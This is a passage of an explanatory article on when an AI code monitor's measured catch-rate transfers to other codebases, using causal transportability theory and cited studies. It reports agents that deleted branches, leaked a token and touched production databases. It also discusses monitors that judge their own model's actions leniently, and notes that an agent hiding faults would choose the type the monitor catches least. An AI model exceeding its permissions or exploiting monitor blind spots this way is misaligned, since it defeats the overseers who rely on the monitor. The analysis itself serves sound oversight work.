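# When the measured catch-rate of an AI code monitor holds in other codebases

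## What a monitor's catch-rate measures and what differs between codebases

An AI coding agent is a language model that can read a software project, edit its files and run commands in it. Organisations that use such agents often also run a monitor, a second automated system that reads the agent's code or actions and flags possible bugs, security holes or actions the user did not allow. Most monitors are language models too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built one into its coding tool Claude Code after incidents in which agents deleted remote branches because they misread an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations against a production database.

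Developers test a monitor in one or a few codebases, and users then rely on the result in many others. Suppose a monitor caught 85% of the faults that testers planted in one repository. A company whose repository is older, written in another language and shaped by different coding habits wants to know what share of faults the monitor will catch there. The answer depends on what the 85% measures.

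### The basic terms

In an example test of 1,000 code changes, testers put a known fault (a planted defect) into 100 and leave the other 900 harmless. The monitor raises an alarm on 85 of the faulty changes and 18 of the harmless ones.

- The catch-rate is the share of truly bad cases on which the monitor raises an alarm: 85 of 100, or 85%. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and true positive rate.
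- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises an alarm: 18 of 900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be truly bad cases: 85 of 103, or 83%.
- The alarm threshold is the suspicion score above which the monitor raises an alarm. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the testers move the threshold from 60 to 80, the same monitor might catch only 70 of the faulty changes and raise 5 false alarms.
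- The source codebase is the one where the evaluation took place, here the repository with the 1,000 test changes. The target codebase is the one where somebody wants to rely on the result, say a payment system with 10,000 changes a month.

Precision can drop sharply between source and target even when the catch-rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. If 20 of the payment system's 10,000 changes are bad, and both rates carry over exactly, the monitor catches 17 of them and raises about 200 false alarms. Precision falls from 83% to 8% because bad changes are rarer. In the limiting case, there are none to catch. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, reports 31 warnings from automatic checkers across 168 finished code changes. The changes held no real bugs of the kinds the checkers looked for, so all 31 warnings were false, precision was zero, and the catch-rate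 was undefined.

### What a catch-rate belongs to

A catch-rate depends on the monitor, its threshold, the agent it watches, the kind of bad case and the codebase, although people often quote it as a property of the monitor alone.

A monitor's catch-rate depends partly on how readily it raises an alarm, so it means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code works in stages, and gu-log (2026) reproduces the company's figures for the first stage alone and for the full pipeline. The first stage raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The full pipeline cut false alarms to 0.4% but missed 17% of those cases, so the catch-rate fell from 93% to 83%. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) reports a larger trade-off for a system that checks code without running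 it: a less sensitive alarm rule cut false alarms from 50% to 20% and the catch-rate from 76% to 42%.

A monitor's catch-rate can depend on which agent wrote the code, because some monitors are more lenient towards some authors. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models as monitors and found that they often rate an action more favourably when they have just produced it. The effect shrank or vanished for actions by other models or by humans. If a company measures its monitor on stored code from other models, then uses the monitor's own model to write the code it checks, the measured catch-rate will probably be too high.

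Then there is the kind of case. The full Claude Code pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, against the 17% of real oversteps. An outside test, described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, went much worse: the tool intercepted only 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission. That makes catch-rates of 94%, 83% and 19% for what is nominally one monitor. These figures are compatible, because the outside testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other to probe the boundary. (The middle figure rests on 52 cases, so a single case moves it by two points.)

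A catch-rate can change with no change in the monitor's skill if the case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases, changes. Suppose the 100 planted faults consist of 80 easy ones, of which the monitor catches 76, and 20 hard ones, of which it catches 9, giving the 85%. In a target with 20 easy and 80 hard faults, the same skill on each kind would catch 19 easy faults and 36 hard ones, or 55%. When only the mix has changed and its new proportions are known, weighting the catch-rate for each kind by those proportions gives the correct overall rate. Causal theory states when such a correction is valid.

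The catch-rate can depend heavily on the codebase. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), coding agents searched 20 open-source repositories for bugs, and the catch-rate was the share they found of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and effort setting, it ranged from about 3% on sqlglot, a library that parses database queries, to over 40% on liquidjs, a template engine. The number of bugs in a repository did not explain the spread, and the same repositories tended to be hard across combinations.

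### What can differ between codebases

Much of the evidence on particular features comes from code reviewers and bug finders. They fit the definition of a monitor used here, but they look for honest mistakes, and the results may not hold for faults that an agent has hidden on purpose.

Catch-rate could vary with programming language because a monitor may have seen less Rust than Python in training, and because memory-safe languages rule out whole classes of faults. In *PROBE* the average catch-rate was 25.4% on TypeScript and 10.8% on Python. This gap is weak evidence for an effect of language, because the rate on JavaScript, which is TypeScript without the type annotations, was only 12.0%, and rates within Python ranged from 3% to 52% across repositories (the top one had only six bugs). Two Python projects with low rates supplied 941 of the 1,544 Python bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026),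 in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI code reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source repositories and found no significant effect of language after adjusting for other features. All five languages they tested are popular, so the result does not extend to rare languages.

False-alarm rates can vary with programming language even where catch-rates do not. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) studies a related task, detecting AI-written code. Its detector was tested on 19,445 repository files from before 2022, using a single threshold set on development data. One version raised false alarms on 0.55% of all the files and 2.21% of those in C.

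The size of a change seems to affect the catch-rate more than the size of the repository. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug fell by about 41% with a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of changed lines. From a starting catch-rate of 72%, that would mean a drop to about 60%. Once they adjusted for change size, repository size had no significant effect. The catch-rate should therefore be lower in a target codebase where agents submit large changes than in a source codebase where they submit small ones. It should also be lower where changes mix source code, tests and configuration, because the reviewers did worse on those too.

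How far a change reaches across files is separate from its length. A three-line edit can break a caller in a distant module, and a monitor that sees only the edit cannot detect the break. In the same study, the odds of a catch were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required other files, project knowledge or a running program to detect. Visible bugs made up 46.1% of the open-source tasks and 22.8% of the 800 further tasks that Yang and colleagues took from two large proprietary repositories. The reviewers' catch-rates dropped by up to 25.5% on the proprietary tasks. Adjusting for visibility explained only a fifth of that drop. The rest may come from the domain knowledge that a private codebase requires.

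Whether a pattern is a fault depends on local conventions. An exact comparison of two sums of money is a bug when the program stores them as floating-point numbers, which carry rounding errors, but harmless when it stores whole cents. Five of the 31 false warnings in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* were comparisons of whole cents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports a larger error in a pattern meant to find path traversal, an attack that reaches files outside a permitted folder. The uncorrected pattern also matched ordinary import statements with relative paths, which inflated the count of that fault about 150-fold. This error would not have appeared in a codebase without relative imports.

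Tests and documentation can help or hurt a monitor. A monitor that can run a good test suite can use it to confirm a suspicion. In *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?*, a verifier that used test execution had a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, against 50% for the one that only read the code. But comments and descriptions can mislead a monitor. On one task from the browser-automation project Selenium, every model that Yang and colleagues examined approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the change description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Thin documentation would have removed this false reassurance, but also the context that helps in other cases.

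What counts as normal behaviour matters most for monitors that watch actions. Copying files to a cloud storage bucket can be routine at one company and a leak at another. According to gu-log, users of the Claude Code monitor can list the domains, code-hosting organisations and buckets they regard as internal, and by default the monitor trusts only the current repository. A company that keeps the default will probably see more false alarms if its work extends beyond a single repository. A company that lists too much as internal will miss real leaks.

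The last difference is who labels a case as bad. *PROBE* counted a finding only if the maintainers had fixed that bug within 18 months. By this standard, no configuration had a precision above 8.1%. Yet when a panel of AI judges examined a sample of the findings that matched no maintainer's fix, it confirmed 84% of them as real bugs. Standards also differ between owners. Of the 14 false alarms analysed for the code-reading verifier, 43% concerned missing exception handling. A company's rules may require exception handling even where the code works without it, and there those false alarms would count as catches.

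How precisely the owners write their rules can affect the catch-rate as much as what the rules are. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested twelve monitors that check an agent against written rules. Catch-rates ranged from 75.0% to 89.4% when the rules were given as definitions, and from 93.9% to 98.7% with examples. Every monitor's false-alarm rate was also lower with examples.

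### Three different claims

"The monitor transfers" can mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the monitor still works in the target codebase, meaning that it raises alarms on bad cases clearly more often than on harmless ones, with a false-alarm rate the owners can tolerate. A monitor whose catch-rate drops from 85% to 55% while its false-alarm rate stays at 2% still works in this sense. This claim may be enough for a company whose alternative is no monitor.

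A stronger claim is that the measured catch-rate is still correct in another codebase. Anyone calculating the remaining risk needs this claim. With 20 bad changes a month, a catch-rate of 85% lets 3 through and a rate of 55% lets 9 through, and a decision to drop human review could reasonably depend on the difference. Even plentiful evidence that the monitor works in another codebase does not establish its catch-rate there.

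The third claim is that several monitors rank in the same order in the source and target codebases, so the best in one is also the best in the other. A buyer choosing between products needs this ranking but not the exact rates. The ranking can hold even when the rates change. When Paina and colleagues compared only five of the 20 repositories, every configuration's catch-rate rose by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, but the order stayed roughly the same. Some of this agreement is expected because the five repositories are among the 20. The order varies more between individual repositories. Muse Spark 1.3 found more of the bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in pypdf (27.8% against 24.2%) but fewer in weasyprint (9.7% against 16.5%), though both repositories are Python projects that handle documents.

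Rankings can also change when only the wording of the rules changes. Among the twelve monitors in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Inception's Mercury Decide had the tenth-highest catch-rate with definitions and tied for the highest with one set of examples, while Respan's Span-02 fell from second to tenth. With those examples, all twelve catch-rates were within five points of each other, so choosing a lower-ranked monitor would have reduced the catch-rate only slightly.

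### Which codebases evaluations draw on

How often a user must rely on one of these claims depends on how closely the usual test codebases resemble their own. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 and separated those that use large language models from those that do not. The two groups use 31 and 60 distinct datasets, respectively.

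| Share of datasets | Without large language models (60) | With large language models (31) |
|---|---|---|
| One language only | 58% | 32% |
| Nine or more languages | 2% | 16% |
| Include Java | about 60% | about 45% |
| Include Python | about 15% | about 55% |
| Language not stated | 23% | 16% |

In the newer group, C++ appears in about 32% of datasets, C in 26%, JavaScript and Go in 19% each, and C# in 16%. Coverage has widened, but a team working in a less common language will still find few tests that include it. A single average over nine languages also does not give the rate for any one of them. Khan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold some languages out of training and report those results separately.

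Most of the datasets come from open-source projects, with a smaller number from private companies and programming courses. According to the survey, companies may never release their own datasets, so the published ones may represent industrial practice poorly. Selection rules narrow the open-source sample further. Yang and colleagues began with the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub and kept those with more than 2,000 proposed changes and more than 200 contributors. Paina and colleagues took only actively developed projects of at most 200,000 lines that need no special hardware or outside services. Such rules make evaluation practical, but they exclude small, young and very large projects. The two proprietary repositories in the study by Yang and colleagues averaged more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source ones.

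## Causal conditions for carrying a catch-rate to another codebase

Many private codebases differ greatly from the usual test codebases, so most people who rely on a published catch-rate are assuming that it carries over. In their research on causal inference, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result is transportable, which means that such an assumption holds. A result is transportable from one setting (the source) to another (the target) if someone can compute its value for the target from experiments in the source, some data from the target, and stated assumptions about what the two settings share.

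Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers usually list threats to applying a result in a new setting but rarely state the assumptions that would allow it. For a code monitor, these threats include differences in programming language, change size and conventions. To determine whether such a difference changes the catch-rate and how to correct for it, one has to specify where it acts in the process that leads from a bad change to an alarm.

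### Graphs, interventions and selection diagrams

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each variable takes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the graph. A missing arrow is also an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

The causal graph for a monitor can have just three variables. Bad is whether a code change contains a fault, Alarm is whether the monitor flags the change, and Tests is whether the surrounding module has good tests. Arrows run from Bad and Tests to Alarm, because the monitor responds to the fault and can use the tests to confirm a suspected fault. A third arrow runs from Tests to Bad, because an agent leaves fewer mistakes where failing tests expose them.

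An intervention sets a variable's value directly. Pearl writes do(bad) for making a change bad regardless of what would have happened otherwise. In the graph, this removes every arrow into Bad and keeps the others. Planting a fault in a randomly chosen change is such an intervention. The catch-rate for planted faults is therefore P(alarm | do(bad)), the probability of an alarm when testers make a change bad.

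Even in the same codebase, the catch-rate for faults that agents make themselves, P(alarm | bad), can differ from the rate measured on planted faults. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of faults in modules with tests and 60% in modules without, and each type of module receives half of all changes. Testers who plant faults in randomly chosen changes will measure 75%. If 80% of the agents' faults are in modules without tests, the monitor will catch only 66% of all the agents' faults.

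A selection diagram is the causal graph shared by the source and target codebases, plus a node S for each mechanism that may differ between them. An arrow runs from S to the variable that the mechanism sets. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, the diagram includes this arrow whenever the codebases might differ in how the variable responds to its causes, or in the background factors that affect it. Leaving the arrow out requires the stronger assumption that the mechanism is the same in both. If S nodes point at every variable, the codebases have no known mechanism in common, and nothing learned in one applies to the other.

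A catch-rate within a group, such as the 90% for modules with tests, carries over as long as the chance of an alarm on a planted fault in that group does not depend on which codebase the fault is in. In symbols, Alarm is independent of S given Bad and the grouping features Z, in the diagram with the arrows into Bad removed. Pearl and Bareinboim call features that meet this condition S-admissible.

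One can check the condition by tracing every path from S to Alarm, whichever way the arrows point. Grouping by a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it, so grouping by Tests blocks S → Tests → Alarm. The exception is a variable that both neighboring arrows on the path point into, which blocks the path until someone groups by it or by one of its effects. For example, engineers might revert a change more readily if the monitor flagged it, and also more readily at strict companies. Testing the monitor only on reverted changes would then make company and alarm correlated in a way they are not among changes in general.

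### Four places where codebases can differ

The correction depends on which variable S points to.

| What differs | S points to | Catch-rate in the target | Data required from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often changes are bad | Bad | Same as in the source | None |
| Features that exist before the change | Those features | Source rates by feature, weighted by shares of all changes | Features of ordinary changes |
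| Features that a bad change alters | Those features | Source rates by feature, weighted by shares of bad changes | Features of bad changes |
| How the monitor responds to the same bad change | Alarm | No formula from source results | A new measurement of the catch-rate |

If the target differs only in that its agents make bad changes less often, S points only to Bad. Planting a fault removes every arrow into Bad, so no path leads from S to Alarm, and the catch-rate carries over without adjustment. This is why the payment system described earlier could keep a catch-rate of 85% while its precision fell to 8%.

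A catch-rate also carries over unchanged when the codebases differ only in something that has no influence on the alarm. Recognising this takes causal knowledge, because the recorded data can look the same in cases where the result carries over and cases where it may not. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a medical trial in Los Angeles records language skill but not age. Language skill has no effect on the outcome, but it varies with age, which does. Suppose people in New York have different language scores. The Los Angeles result applies there without correction if they are the same age but learned languages earlier, but it may not if they are older.

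A software equivalent might be a team's effort estimates for its tasks. The monitor isn't given these estimates, but they rise with the difficulty of the code. They may be higher in the target codebase because its code is harder, which affects the catch-rate, or because its team estimates more cautiously, which does not. Reweighting by the estimates would usually correct only part of the error if the code is harder, and would introduce an error if the team is more cautious.

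Reweighting is the right correction for features that exist before the agent makes a change and that influence the alarm directly, such as the language of a file or the tests around it. S points to the feature, and grouping by the feature blocks the path to Alarm. With P for the source, P* for the target and z for a value of the feature, the transport formula is:

P*(alarm | do(bad)) = sum over z of P(alarm | do(bad), z) × P*(z)

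To estimate the target's catch-rate, the company multiplies the source catch-rate for each type of module by the share of the target's changes in that type, then adds up the results. With the rates of 90% and 60% from above, a target where 10% of changes fall in modules with tests has a catch-rate of 63% instead of 75%. For this correction, the company needs to count its changes in each type of module, but it doesn't need labelled faults. The result is the catch-rate for faults planted at random in the target. For faults that agents make themselves, the company has to use each type's share of bad changes instead of its share of all changes.

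The bad change itself alters some features. A fault that leaks data needs extra lines to collect and send the data, so an arrow runs from Bad to Size. Another runs from Size to Alarm, because monitors tend to do worse on large changes. If agents in the target write longer code for the same purpose, S points to Size. Weights from ordinary changes are then wrong, and the formula becomes:

P*(alarm | do(bad)) = sum over z of P(alarm | do(bad), z) × P*(z | bad)

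Suppose the monitor catches 90% of small bad changes and 50% of large ones. In the target codebase, 80% of all changes are small, but only 30% of bad changes are. Weighting the two catch-rates by the shares of small and large changes among all changes gives 82%, while using the shares among bad changes gives 62%. The 82% figure would be correct only if 80% of bad changes were also small.

For planted faults, this formula also assumes that no hidden cause affects both Bad and Size. Long unsupervised sessions could be such a cause, if they lead to both larger changes and more faults. The same weights remain correct for the agents' own faults, provided that the alarm depends only on the fault and the size. To get around a hidden cause, Pearl and Bareinboim mention a second experiment that intervenes in the target and measures how the feature responds. In medicine this can save money, because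 cholesterol is quicker to observe than heart disease. It doesn't save money for a monitor, because once testers have planted faults in the target, running the monitor on them costs little more and measures the catch-rate directly. The formula is most useful to a company that knows the features of its past bad changes but can no longer replay them.

Reweighting doesn't help when S points to Alarm, because no grouping can block a direct arrow. In that case, the monitor reacts differently in the two codebases to faults that match on every recorded feature. This can happen even though the monitor is the same program in both, because the definition of the S arrow includes unrecorded background factors. Suppose the target relies on an in-house library that was absent from the language model's training data. The monitor may miss a misuse of this library that it would catch in a public one. Unless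 the graph includes familiarity with the library as a variable, this difference amounts to an arrow from S to Alarm.

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect trivially transportable when data from the target alone determine it. For a monitor, that means measuring the catch-rate again in the target codebase. The alternative is to record the missing feature, library familiarity, and reweight the source results by it, which works only if the source has cases of both familiar and unfamiliar libraries.

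An analyst who leaves an arrow out of the causal diagram can't detect the omission from the reweighting calculation. In *PROBE*, catch-rates varied widely within Python, so grouping by language alone would have produced a definite figure for each Python repository, and several of those figures would have been badly wrong.

### When only the case mix changes

Each kind of fault is weighted by its share among bad changes, because the bad change determines the kind of fault. A hypothetical monitor might catch 95% of simple faults, 80% of faults visible only with a second file, and 40% of faults disguised as ordinary work.

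| Kind of fault | Catch-rate | Share in source | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Visible only with a second file | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Disguised | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall catch-rate | | 85% | 57.5% |

The source total is 57 + 24 + 4 = 85 percentage points, and the target total is 9.5 + 24 + 24 = 57.5. The overall rate falls by 27.5 points even though the monitor catches the same share of each kind as before. A team that saw only the totals might blame the target's programming language and retrain the monitor unnecessarily.

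A change of mix can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. A second monitor with rates of 85%, 80% and 60% on the three kinds would catch 81% in the source, below the first monitor's 85%. In the target it would catch 68.5%, 11 points more than the first. The ranking holds under every mix only if one monitor is at least as good as the other on each kind.

Many companies do not know their mix of faults. The overall catch-rate is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of fault, so here it must lie between 40% and 95%, and these companies can count on only 40%. A company that knows at least half of its faults are simple can count on 67.5%, the catch-rate when half are simple and half are disguised.

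An agent that hides faults on purpose chooses the mix of fault types. If it can work out which type the monitor catches least often, it has a strong reason to use that type, and the catch-rate to plan for is then 40%.

Even the 40% holds only if the catch-rate for each kind of fault carries over, which requires that there be no arrow from S to Alarm. The categories can also be too broad. Suppose half of the disguised faults in the source belong to a variety that the monitor catches 70% of the time, and half to one that it catches 10% of the time. The monitor then catches 40% of the disguised faults in the source, but it would catch only 10% of the faults from an agent that uses only the harder variety. A kind of fault that never occurred in the source has no measured rate.

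Only 10 of 100 faults planted in the source mix are disguised, so the catch-rate for disguised faults, which matters most to a cautious company, is estimated from ten cases. Testers who plant equal numbers of each kind learn more about the kind the monitor catches least often, and they can still calculate the overall rate for any mix.

### Uses in software engineering so far

Few researchers have applied this theory to software. Javidian, Jamshidi and Valtorta (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems*, used selection diagrams to study how configuration options affect a program's performance. They compared 65 changes of environment (hardware, workload or software version) across four systems: a logic solver (SPEAR), a database (SQLite), a video encoder (x264) and a machine-learning library (XGBoost). Each system had 12 to 16 options, and the data covered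 between 1,000 and 16,384 configurations per system.

For each environment, Javidian and colleagues inferred a causal graph from statistical independence in the data and some expert knowledge. Usually fewer than six options affected performance. In one x264 environment, only 4 of the 16 options affected encoding time. They then added an S node pointing at performance and asked whether the effect of an option was transportable. The effect was transportable between environments that shared the same graph, even for some pairs that differed greatly.

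This result is weaker than it sounds because all the transportable effects were trivially transportable, meaning the formula uses only measurements from the target and none from the source. This is largely because Javidian and colleagues drew an arrow from S to performance in every comparison. They also did not use one environment to predict an effect in another and then check the prediction. The short list of options worth measuring may still carry over. By analogy, a company could learn from tests elsewhere which features of its code to record, but it would still have to measure the catch-rates itself.

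New measurements are also easier to get for performance than for a monitor. Anyone can run SQLite and time it, but a monitor's log does not show which of the changes that raised no alarm were bad. Javidian and colleagues apply a condition for learning from incomplete samples, which is that inclusion in the sample must be independent of the outcome, given the cause. Choosing configurations by their settings meets this condition. Reviewing only the changes that raised an alarm violates it, because inclusion then depends on the outcome. Such a review can measure the monitor's precision but not its catch-rate.

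Seven years later, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* that, to their knowledge, nobody had adopted transportability methods in software engineering. They mean methods that combine an experiment with a larger set of observational data to estimate an effect in a wider population. Javidian and colleagues (2019) made no such estimate, so their study does not clearly contradict this claim.

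Frattini and colleagues demonstrate the methods with a simulation of human code reviewers working with or without AI. About 175 of the 1,000 simulated reviewers took part in an experiment. Less experienced reviewers were more likely to take part and gained more from AI. The true average gain across all 1,000 reviewers was 16.7 on an invented performance scale.

Over 50 runs, the simple difference between reviewers with and without AI greatly overestimated this gain. A linear model that allowed for experience came closer but was still too high, because the benefit did not decline linearly with experience. Two transportability methods also used the distribution of experience in the wider population. The middle half of each method's estimates included the true value, though one method's estimates varied much more than the other's.

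The simulation confirms that the correction works when its assumptions are true. Experience was the only feature that altered the benefit, and the simulated researchers knew everyone's experience exactly. The paper includes no real case, so it doesn't show whether real software projects come close to these conditions.

Two of the preconditions that Frattini and colleagues list are especially relevant to monitors. First, among cases with the same recorded features, the effect must be the same in the sample and the population, which is close to the independence condition above. Second, every type of case in the target must have some chance of appearing in the experiment, a condition called positivity. If the source has no files longer than 2,000 lines, reweighting its results cannot give a catch-rate for the longer files in the target.

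Frattini and colleagues note that researchers often study programs that are small, open-source or seeded with artificial bugs, and they see this as the same problem as experimenting on students instead of professionals. Once a study has a sample of students, they recommend recruiting a few senior engineers rather than many more students. The equivalent when measuring a monitor's catch-rate is to plant a few faults in the rare and awkward parts of a codebase before adding more to the ordinary parts.

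### How much the diagrams require people to know

To justify leaving arrows out of a selection diagram, an analyst has to know which differences between two codebases could affect the monitor's alarms. Nobody has a complete list of these differences for a language model, because even its developers cannot fully explain how it responds to code. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their diagrams require more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, and that analysts may have only part of it. But they argue that every attempt to justify a transfer requires this knowledge, and that a diagram at least exposes the assumptions to criticism.

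The reply is correct, but it does not help a company fill in the diagram. A company that copies the 85% from a vendor's report is assuming that no S node has an open path to Alarm. Most engineers would not make so strong a claim if they had to write it down. Drawing the diagram may persuade them to drop the claim without giving them a better estimate of the catch-rate.

Monitors are easier to analyze than patients in one respect, because their inputs are known. A monitor receives only the change, its instructions and perhaps some surrounding files. If the model, instructions and threshold stay the same, the codebase can influence the alarm only through that text. Grouping by the entire text would therefore meet the independence condition, but it would be useless because the target's texts hardly ever occur in the source, which violates positivity. Broad features such as language and size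 have plenty of overlap but miss much of what the monitor responds to. Any practical choice of features is therefore a compromise between independence and overlap.

A company can also test its diagram more easily than a doctor can. Suppose the source catch-rate for some kind of fault is 80%, and testers plant 20 such faults in the target. If the monitor catches only 8, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall, and the diagram is probably missing either a feature that matters or an arrow from S to Alarm. If it catches 14, the result is compatible with both an unchanged rate and a substantial drop. Where no test is possible, Frattini and colleagues recommend calculating how far an unrecorded feature could bias the result.

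### Whether selection diagrams can handle varying effects

Epidemiologists have questioned whether the diagrams require more than necessary. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, point out that the approach requires both the outcomes with treatment and the outcomes without it to be equal between populations once the analyst has grouped by the recorded features. The analyst must then account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Clinical researchers have traditionally assumed only that the size of the effect is the same, which requires accounting for the features that alter the effect.

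For a monitor, the outcome without treatment is an alarm on a harmless change. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2% in the source and 10% in the target, because the target contains many odd but harmless constructions. In the simplest selection diagram, S then points to Alarm, and the catch-rate does not carry over. But the monitor may still recognise real faults as well as before, so discarding what the source test established seems wasteful.

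Assuming that the effect is the same size in both codebases requires choosing how to measure it. For example, planting a disguised fault raises the probability of an alarm from 2% to the catch-rate of 40%, a factor of 20. In the target, where the probability of an alarm without a planted fault is 10%, the same factor would give 200%, which is impossible. The effect can also be measured by the probability of no alarm, which falls from 98% to 60%, a factor of about 0.61. Multiplying the target's 90% by this factor leaves 55% of the faults undetected and gives a catch-rate of 45%.

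When a treatment makes an outcome more common, Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend the ratio for the non-event, which here is the monitor's silence. They derive it from a model in which the treatment causes the outcome in a stable share of the people who would otherwise not have had it. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) traces the idea to a 1958 paper by Mindel Sheps and uses causal models to establish when her preferred ratio is stable between groups of patients.

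*Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) replies that selection diagrams can handle such cases if the analyst draws them in more detail and specifies how the causes combine. It borrows Huitfeldt's example of an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of the players die during the trial, compared with 1% of the others. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die. If the diagram has S pointing directly to death, the analyst can't use it to predict how many people would die in New York if they played.

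The more detailed diagram separates poor health from bad luck with the revolver. S points only to health, the two causes are independent, and either is enough to kill. The Los Angeles figures then imply that the game kills one in six of those who would otherwise survive (16.5 divided by 99). If everyone in New York played, the game would kill a sixth of the 95% who would otherwise survive, bringing total mortality to 20.8%.

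Huitfeldt's ratio gives the same answer, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to represent and justify the calculation. Huitfeldt and colleagues were right that the simple diagram cannot incorporate this kind of knowledge. Cinelli and Pearl's version has the advantage that the assumption of a stable effect follows from a stated mechanism that others can dispute.

Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for children. They used a trial in the Indonesian province of Aceh and the survival rate of untreated children in West Java to predict that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. In the West Java trial, 96.8% did. This is only modest support for the method, because 95.4% survived without treatment and the prediction was likely to be close even if the method was wrong.

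The 45% for disguised faults assumes that planting a fault never silences an alarm. A fault could silence one by replacing a harmless passage that would have set off the monitor. Without this assumption, Cinelli and Pearl's bounds put the target catch-rate between 37% and 45%. Results from two source codebases can show that they don't share a mechanism. If a second source had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a catch-rate of 60%, no single pair of switching probabilities would fit both codebases, leaving sampling error aside.

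The calculation assumes that false alarms and real catches have independent causes, which is doubtful for many monitors. If a monitor relies on a single suspicion score, unfamiliar code might raise that score for harmless and faulty changes alike, or cause the model to miss the real fault. Cinelli and Pearl warn against assuming a stable effect when the two causes share a hidden influence of this kind. The calculation is safer for a monitor with separate parts, such as a fixed list of forbidden commands and a language model that looks for logic faults. If coding habits in the target codebase trigger only the list, the language model's share of the catches can stay the same while the false-alarm rate rises.

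## Estimating the catch-rate in a new codebase, and how uncertain the estimate is

A company that wants the catch-rate for its own agents' faults has to weight the source results by the share of those faults that occurs in each kind of change. Few companies have enough labelled faults to know these shares. Statisticians instead assume that something about bad changes is the same in both codebases. Their two most common assumptions can give different catch-rates for the same monitor.

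### Covariate shift and label shift

Covariate shift means the codebases differ in the features of their changes, but a change with given features is equally likely to be bad in both. Label shift means the codebases differ in how often changes are bad, but the mix of features among bad changes is the same in both, as is the mix among harmless changes.

The example below uses two features: the size of a change and whether the module has tests.

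| Kind of change | Chance of being bad | Catch-rate | All changes, source | Bad changes, source | All changes, target | Bad changes, target, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, tested | 2% | 90% | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Small, untested | 10% | 80% | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Large, tested | 10% | 70% | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Large, untested | 20% | 50% | 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
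| Total | | | 10,000 | 700 | 10,000 | 1,420 |

The monitor catches 490 of the 700 bad changes in the source, or 70%. Under covariate shift, and if the catch-rate for each kind of change is also the same in the target, it would catch 818 of the 1,420 bad changes there, or 58%. The rate is lower because the target has many more large changes in untested modules, where faults are common and the monitor is weakest.

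Under label shift, the catch-rate stays at 70%. If the target had 1,400 bad changes in the same proportions as the source, the monitor would catch 980 of them.

Unlabelled changes can sometimes rule out label shift. In the source codebase, 29% of bad changes and 9% of harmless ones are large and untested. Under label shift, between 9% and 29% of all changes in the target codebase would be large and untested, but the actual share is 50%. Unlabelled changes can't rule out covariate shift, because it allows any mix of features.

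Knowing whether a feature causes faults or results from them can also help in choosing between covariate shift and label shift. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption for features that lead to faults, such as missing tests, while label shift suits features that result from faults, such as the extra lines of code needed to leak data. Most codebases probably have both types of feature, so neither assumption will be exactly true.

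*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that covariate shift can also stop holding as soon as an analyst drops a feature, whereas label shift still holds. Suppose the company in the example records only size. Then 4.3% of small changes are bad in the source and 7.3% in the target, because more of the target's small changes lack tests. A calculation based on size alone gives a catch-rate of 63% instead of 58%. Tasche proves that, in general, covariate shift still holds only if the remaining features contain all the information about the label that the full set did. A monitor reads the whole text of a change, and a short list of features is very unlikely to meet this condition.

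### Carrying over precision or the catch-rate

A company can run a monitor on its own changes without labelling any of them, so it can use the alarm as a feature. If the alarm is the only feature, then under covariate shift the precision and the share of bad changes among those without an alarm are the same in both codebases. Under label shift, the catch-rate and false-alarm rate are the same instead.

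*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) examines the same choice for medical markers, such as a BRCA1 mutation as a sign of future breast cancer. In the paper's model, a person develops the disease only if they have a cause that every case requires and either the marker or an alternative cause. For breast cancer, the required cause might be whatever turns an early growth malignant, and the alternative might be smoking.

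In the numerical example, the marker, the required cause and the alternative cause are all more common in the target than in the source. The share of people with the disease is 47% in the source and 62% in the target.

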